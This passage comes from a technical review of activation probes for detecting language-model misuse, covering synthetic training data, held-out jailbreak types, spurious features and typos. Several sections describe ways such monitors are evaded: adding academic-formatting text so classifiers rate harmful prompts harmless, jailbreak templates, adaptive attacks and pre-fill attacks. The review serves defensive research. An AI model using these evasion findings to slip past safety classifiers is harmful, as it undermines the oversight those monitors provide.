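A probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets. This means the chance of ranking a low-stakes example above a high-stakes one rose from under 1% to an average of 8.4%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes examples.

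Synthetic training data can't explain all of the misses. The best language model in the comparison caught only 55% at the same false positive rate. "High-stakes" is also vague. When the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with each other 78% of the time and with GPT-4o 87% of the time. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the test can't reveal mistakes the probe learned from those labels.

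The word-use measure did not predict the probe's performance well. The red-team prompts were closest to the training data by this measure, but the probe did worse on them (0.90) than on the chatbot conversations (0.95). Unclear labels may be part of the reason, because the researchers agreed with each other least often about the red-team prompts, only 58% of the time.

The drop could have causes other than a difference between human and machine writing. Checkervarty generated new high-stakes training data with four language models and tested probes for Gemma 3 27B on four of the same datasets. With 590 training examples and a generation prompt that described the test conversations, the average AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 on the chatbot conversations and the two medical datasets, but 0.82 on ToolACE, the only synthetic dataset of the four.

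McKenzie and colleagues offer an explanation for the ToolACE result. Giving someone a share price is usually routine, but it becomes high-stakes when the agent provides live trading information for a financial company. Few of their training messages would teach a probe this distinction, and making the messages sound more human wouldn't help.

### What a few real examples added

Four of the outside datasets had separate examples for development. McKenzie and colleagues further trained their synthetic-data probe on some of these examples. Just 32 of them, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, improved the results. With more examples, the probe outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to do the same task. Even with 256 outside examples, probes trained on both synthetic and outside data did better than probes trained on the outside examples alone.

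Training on the two kinds of data one after the other worked slightly better than mixing them. In the mixture, the researchers repeated each outside example five times, but 32 of them would still make up only 2% of the training set.

For a misuse probe, half of 32 examples means 16 real attacks. In the earlier example of a service with 10 harmful exchanges per million, someone would have to read about 1.6 million random exchanges to find 16. Red-team transcripts are a more practical source.

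Checkervarty compared generated examples directly with ones from the same sources as the test data. Besides high stakes, the comparison covered the harmful-reply task described earlier, which is closer to misuse. The ranges are across the four generators:

| Training data | AUROC, high-stakes situations | AUROC, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 590 generated examples, general prompt | 0.84–0.90 | 0.87–0.89 |
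| 590 generated examples, prompt describing the test conversations | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 |
| 80 examples from the test sources | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| The most examples tried from the test sources (590 and 170) | 0.96 | 0.95 |

For harmful replies, training on 80 examples from the test sources worked better than training on 590 from any generator. However, most of the harmful-reply data isn't real conversation. Much of it is moral dilemmas rewritten as chats, and some of the harmless replies are template refusals. The advantage may therefore come from training on data made the same way as the test data, which a developer can't do for future attacks.

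One of the four harmful-reply datasets uses answers from human red-teaming, with ordinary chatbot conversations as the harmless class. Probes trained on generated data had an average AUROC of 0.74 on this dataset, compared with 0.93 or more on the other three, even though the generation prompt described this kind of conversation.

Checkervarty tried two other ways of prompting for this dataset. With only a one-sentence description of the dataset, performance levelled off at about 0.69. When a language model read samples from the dataset and wrote the generation prompts, it levelled off between 0.87 and 0.92. The samples evidently contained useful information that the written descriptions left out. A developer with a few red-team transcripts could try the same method.

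Another option is to have a model write variations of the few real examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) did this for spam emails, starting with one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing it 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the generating model's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other.

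Peng and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from 1,000 variants of each attack, perhaps because theirs covered many different requests. Spam is also much simpler to detect than misuse, so extra copies could become harmful at a quite different point for a misuse probe.

### Answers that another model wrote

Another problem is that the answers in synthetic exchanges are often off-policy, meaning that the model whose activations the probe reads didn't produce them naturally. This doesn't affect a probe that reads only prompts, since users write those anyway. But a probe for whole exchanges might train on a helpful-only model's direct answers and then have to score a jailbroken model's answers, which may be full of role-play or code words.

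How much this mismatch matters probably depends on the behaviour. Checkervarty cites a study by Kirch and colleagues, which found that the method of generating data matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind an answer rather than its surface form. Lying is an example, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. A model that processes another model's lie may represent it differently from a lie of its own.

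Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous regardless of which model wrote them or why. Off-policy answers should therefore cause fewer problems for misuse probes than for lie detectors, although none of these studies tested this.

On-policy data doesn't guarantee that a detector will generalise either. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples by putting models in 12 settings designed to elicit lies, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but AUROC on other types reached only 0.70 to 0.75. Combining more datasets didn't close the gap.

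The detectors transferred best between similar settings. For example, training on cases where a model denied being able to read ASCII art helped detect a model that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. These detectors were fine-tuned models rather than probes. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, so some of the failures may come from disagreement about what counts as a lie.

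### A spurious sign of harmlessness

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers for bioweapons requests on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one they called "human". They found a mismatch between synthetic and human-written prompts, but describe their results as preliminary.

The study compared ordinary probes with classifiers that use dictionary features. Dictionary learning rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, where each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. A developer can look at the texts that activate a feature to see what the classifier is using.

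The researchers had to combine the features from all the tokens in a prompt. Taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt worked best on the synthetic sets, but using only the last token's features worked better on the human set. A developer with only synthetic tests would have chosen the wrong method. Taking the highest values may have done worse on the human set because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and therefore many more ways to fit quirks of the synthetic data.

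Inspecting the features revealed one such quirk. A feature that strongly predicted "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. It appeared in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic sets but stayed about the same on the human set.

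Relying on this feature also left the classifiers open to attack. When the researchers added text that activated the feature to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier scored almost all of them as harmless. The ordinary probe had learned the same shortcut, but its weights alone didn't reveal it. When the researchers used its largest weights to look for a weakness, they found phrases that had far less effect.

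Later studies disagree about whether dictionary features make better classifiers. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested dictionary features on harmful requests disguised with new jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes using about 20 dictionary features did well on familiar jailbreaks but distinctly worse on new ones.

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report from the interpretability company Goodfire, found the opposite for detecting personal data such as names and addresses. The developers trained only on synthetic text, to avoid using customers' details, and tested on real messages in English and Japanese. Feature-based probes lost much less performance on the real messages than probes on raw activations did. But the task was to label individual tokens, and on English-only synthetic data the feature-based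 probes had no advantage. Neither result shows which kind of probe would detect misuse better in real traffic.

Dictionary features are more clearly useful for inspecting a dataset, but deleting a suspicious feature may achieve little. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, removed 14 features that depended on particular datasets from a classifier for malicious prompts, and its AUROC barely changed because other features made up for them. Adding harmful prompts that ask for academic formatting is a more promising remedy for the academic-formatting shortcut.

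### Checking for differences before deployment

Developers can look for such shortcuts without dictionary features by training a classifier to predict each text's source. Fomin did this with 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A simple classifier identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and 96.6% of the time from dictionary features. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could predict the label by identifying the dataset.

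High accuracy on this check doesn't prove a shortcut, because datasets also differ in subject. A more precise version would compare harmless synthetic text with harmless human text on the same subject. If a classifier can tell them apart, the developer should compare the misuse scores the probe gives to each. Consistently higher scores for the synthetic text would suggest that the probe treats a generator's style as a sign of harm.

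Removing information about the data's source from the activations can remove useful information too. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall. It rose by 21.4 points on one set of attacks and fell by 34.4 on another. Balancing the data is safer. For example, developers can use the same generator to write both harmful and harmless examples, and add human-written text to both classes.

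Length deserves its own check because it is easy to measure. If 80% of the harmful examples are over 200 tokens long and 80% of the harmless ones are shorter, a rule that only counts tokens is 80% accurate on a balanced set. Kale and Vishwanath's baseline showed how well a few such measurements can work. A developer can also test a classifier based on word counts, as McKenzie and colleagues did, and compare the probe with these simple rules on outside data. Their probe far outperformed the word-based classifier on that data, which is good evidence that the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

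Holding out an entire source gives a more realistic test than a random split. In Fomin's experiments, the AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The effect on false alarms can be much larger. A classifier trained on emails from the energy company Enron flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails, while one trained without them flagged 17.4%.

The most direct check is to test on attacks that people wrote, and even a small set can reveal a serious problem. If a probe catches 95% of synthetic attacks but only 35 of 50 (70%) written by different people, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on the human-written attacks runs from about 56% to 81%. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap.

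## Attack types and phrasings absent from the training data

Attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, so even a good collection of human-written attacks will lack some that are later used against a probe. Researchers estimate how much this matters by leaving an attack type or a whole dataset out of training and then testing on it. Anthropic's classifiers and Google DeepMind's best probe did well on jailbreaks absent from their training data, but probes trained on public datasets often do much worse.

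### Leaving out one attack type

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, a total that fits if they also included each request in its plain form. Five open models answered the prompts, and an automated grader judged whether each answer was harmful. The team then trained probes on the prompts' activations to predict the grader's verdict, which is an unusual target.

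Every prompt in this dataset contains a harmful request, so the label 0 means the attack failed. A misuse probe should flag failed attacks too.

Kirch and colleagues tested probes on five models. On new prompts from attack methods seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. They then took the ten most successful methods and left each out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes on a Mistral model without explicit safety training did consistently better.

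A probe could get such results by recognising the attack method and ignoring the request. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. A probe that predicts success for every prompt that uses the first method and failure for every prompt that uses the second is 90% accurate. If a third method looks like the first but succeeds only 10% of the time, the same probe is 10% accurate on it. The dataset may also have been small. The median success rate of the methods was 4% or less on three of the models, and if 4% of all attempts succeeded, a balanced dataset would have fewer than 900 examples. The poor transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe can detect harmful requests that are disguised in unfamiliar ways.

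Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested that more directly. The probes had trained only on plain prompts, both harmful and harmless, and read only the last token's activation. Doda tested them on new harmful requests, then on the same requests inside jailbreak templates. The last two columns are for a second classifier, which used the activations of the whole user message:

| Model | Plain requests caught | Same requests in templates caught | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Templates caught, whole message | XSTest flagged, whole message |
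|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The templates raised the miss rate from about 5% to between 13% and 36%. Making the probe 16 times wider changed little for two models and worsened results for the third. The activations of missed jailbreaks differed from those of harmless prompts mostly in directions that barely affected the probe's score.

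The second classifier trained on the same plain prompts. It compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers and fits one statistical model to the sequences from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless ones. The score is the average difference per token between the two log-likelihoods:

*s* = (1/*T*) [log *p*(sequence | harmful) − log *p*(sequence | harmless)]

This caught between 89.8% and 94.5% of the jailbreaks that each probe had missed, even though its training data contained no jailbreaks. As in Google DeepMind's tests, a better way of reading the tokens made up for missing examples. But Doda didn't test harmless requests in the same templates, so the classifier may partly be reacting to the templates.

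Fixed templates are also an easier test than an adaptive attack, which revises its prompts in response to the target. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The highest score among the 300 was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Holding out an attack method isn't enough if the training and test prompts still share requests. Testing on only one request is also a problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors on twelve jailbreak families and points out that the published prompts for one family nearly all contain the same request with different endings, so a probe could do well on them by recognising that request. The researchers therefore combined the attack with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without the attack.

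Leaving a whole dataset out of training removes its requests, its format and its authors' habits at once. Fomin's drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912, described earlier, was for Llama 3.1 8B. Across four models, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher with random splits than with whole datasets left out. Averaging can still obscure the worst failures, because the average includes easy harmless datasets on which the probe does well whether or not they were in the training data.

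Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points even on five datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets, whose source reveals the label, can't fully explain the drop.

To find the features responsible, Fomin measured how much each one's weight depended on any single dataset. If *w* is a feature's weight with all the data and *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ its weight without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

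*r* = the lowest value of *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ / *w* over all datasets

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.1. It probably identifies something about that dataset, such as the layout of its emails. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most influential dictionary features were shortcuts. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap.

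The best token position for reading activations also depended on which dataset was left out of training. Reading the last token of the user's message caught 43% of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, while reading the last token before the answer caught 65%. On a collection of email attacks, reading the last token of the user's message was right 71% of the time, compared with 29% for the last token before the answer. A developer who tested on only one of these datasets could easily have picked the wrong position for the other.

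Combining more public datasets hasn't solved the problem so far. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 29 datasets with 168,440 examples. Their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 with random splits, but their five probe designs scored between 0.81 and 0.92 when they left out one dataset at a time.

### Do probes learn only surface patterns?

Wang and colleagues found that their probes' accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on harmful requests from datasets they were not trained on. They conclude that probes learn to detect trigger words and the form of an instruction instead of harm, and argue that this problem is inherent to probing.

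Three results support this claim. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur in each class, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, and usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where little information from across the prompt can have been combined, were 94% to 98% accurate. In the word-replacement test described earlier, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the altered prompts across four datasets.

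Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A word counter's ability to separate two datasets shows that they are easy to separate, but not that the probe relies on the same words. GPT-4o made the replacements, and its instructions asked for words that sound or look like the originals. One example changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes", so some of the altered prompts may be close to nonsense. False alarms fell sharply when GPT-4o then paraphrased the prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the new sentence structure, but paraphrasing may also have corrected the odd phrases. It would also have made the prompts more like the harmless training data, Alpaca, whose instructions were written by a language model.

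The choice of training data matters more for Wang and colleagues' conclusion. For the tests on unfamiliar datasets, they trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, with Alpaca as the harmless class. The training data had no hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If most of the harmful prompts were questions and most of the harmless ones were commands, a probe could separate them by form alone, and would then miss harmful requests phrased as commands. They found similar drops with other classifiers, layers and models, but never added hard negatives.

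Doda's results suggest that the failure isn't inherent. On Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' probes detected between 8% and 42% of the requests in HarmBench and in AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. Doda's probes detected at least 96% of the requests in each set on three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, although they too were trained on other prompts. The two studies also used different probe designs, so training data may explain only part of the difference.

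In their study of instructions planted in what an AI agent reads, Kale and Vishwanath changed the training data while keeping the classifier the same. When they added only harmless text in the attack's format, the probe's false positive rate on such text fell from 96% to 12%. Adding only matched moments without any planted text left that rate at 89%. Each kind of hard negative apparently removes mainly the shortcut it was designed for.

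The benefit extended to one kind of harmless text that no probe had trained on, instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting. Adding both kinds of hard negative cut false alarms on these from 81% to 33% in familiar applications and from 58% to 15% in new ones. With a threshold set on ordinary traffic from the training applications, the probe also caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, up from 69%. These gains from richer data undercut much of the argument that probes can only learn surface patterns, at least for this related task. Unfamiliar settings remain a problem, because detection there still varied a lot between models and thresholds.

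Wang and colleagues also asked the language models whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on both AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they report this check only for ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, not for the altered prompts or XSTest, so a model that relied on alarming words could also have passed it.

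### More harmful data without harmless data to match

Adding a second source of harmful prompts when the first is too narrow can backfire, as a small control experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows.

Kwon's paper is about pre-fill attacks, which come after the prompt and so can't change its activations. A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same score with or without the attack, even if it has never trained on one. But the probe still has to recognise a harmful request, and Kwon's did so reliably only when the phrasing was familiar. Trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, it gave an average score of 0.97 to AdvBench requests but only 0.49 to the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

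Kwon then added MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, and tested both versions on XSTest:

| Measure on XSTest | AdvBench only | With MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of unsafe prompts | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Average score of harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Harmless prompts flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 12% | 64% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Both averages rose by 0.40. The probe caught more unsafe prompts because it scored almost everything in XSTest higher, not because it got better at telling the two groups apart.

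One likely reason is that training adds the harmful examples' whole activations to the weights, including features unrelated to harm, such as being a short question. Training on harmless short questions would subtract that feature, but if the data has few of them, it stays in the weights and raises the score of every short question.

Suppose an unsafe question has a raw score of 0 and a harmless one has a score of −1.3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.21. If every score rises by 2 on the new data, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.67. The unsafe question still ranks higher, so AUROC doesn't change, but the probe now flags both. These invented scores are close to Kwon's averages, although Kwon didn't test which features caused the shift.

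Adding harmful examples also raises scores, because the probe learns that harm is more common. This effect alone probably can't explain the result, because raising a probability from 0.21 to 0.61 multiplies the odds by about six, which would require roughly six times as many harmful examples.

A higher threshold could remove most of the false alarms on XSTest, but it could also miss harmful requests phrased as commands, whose scores may not have risen. Adding harmless prompts in the style of MaliciousInstruct would address the cause, but Kwon didn't try this. The experiment used one added source and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller with other data or models.

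### Ordinary typing mistakes

Accidental typing mistakes can also make wording unfamiliar to a classifier. David and colleagues tested their linear probe on messages with common mistakes, such as a wrong neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a full stop instead of a question mark. On average, 3.3 characters were changed per message. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

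The probe was trained on clean text and read only the last token of the user's message. A typo strongly changes the activation of the token where it occurs, but the effect fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Typos near the end of the message therefore reduce the probe's accuracy the most.

Training on text with typos reduced the loss from 12.0 percentage points to 3.7. Adding a short fixed text after the message, so that the probe read a few tokens later, reduced it to 0.6 without adding typos to the training data. Averaging the last 16 tokens worked nearly as well. But neither training on typos nor changing the probe design is likely to cover every kind of mistake. When every second word had a typo, a probe that averaged the last 16 tokens still lost 4.5 points, and a small neural network averaged over the whole message lost 16.8.

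### Training on principles instead of attacks

Some researchers have tried to avoid collecting attacks altogether. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) worked on making a model refuse attacks rather than on classifying them. They first trained on harmful requests that a model had refused and jailbreaks that had succeeded. They report that this generalised poorly to unseen jailbreaks, but give no figures.

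Claude Opus 5 then wrote about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, a long description of how Claude should behave. Sharma and colleagues instead used a list of chemical-weapons categories. Most of the documents are stories about an AI character, and the rest are conversations in which someone asks for advice on a difficult choice. None contains a jailbreak or a harmful request.

The researchers used the documents to train an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights. They trained a second adapter on similar documents about careful everyday work and subtracted it from the first to remove the effects of style and format. The share of multi-turn attacks that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted rose by about 30 percentage points with the combined adapter and about 15 with the first adapter alone. The everyday-work adapter made the model easier to attack with single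 prompts, so the protection came from the content of the documents rather than from extra training in general. The effects on three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

These results may not carry over to classifiers. A chat model has already had safety training, and an adapter can make it more likely to refuse requests it already represents as harmful. Kwon's results suggest this is possible, since the models represented requests as harmful even when a pre-fill got them to answer. A probe, however, needs examples that show where the boundary between harmless and harmful requests lies. These documents contain none, so a probe trained to separate the two sets would learn to distinguish moral dilemmas from questions about gardening.

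The adapters also increased refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous by 10 to 18 percentage points. The increase on ordinary traffic would probably be much smaller, but a classifier that can stop an answer may have to keep its false positive rate near 0.1%.

Training on jailbreaks sometimes transfers well. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) also changed models' behaviour, but trained on 2,020 pairs that each contained a harmful request and the same request inside one of five jailbreak templates. They compared the dictionary features of the request's own tokens in the two versions, then shifted the features that the template had changed back towards their values in the plain request. This also made the models safer against an unseen template and six attacks that reword the request. On these unseen attacks, it balanced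 safety and usefulness better than similar methods that shift ordinary activations.

Both prompts in each pair would have the misuse label (1), so a developer couldn't train a misuse probe on the pairs alone. The pairs could show how a template changes the activations, but the developer would also need harmless requests in the same templates to teach the probe which of those changes to ignore.
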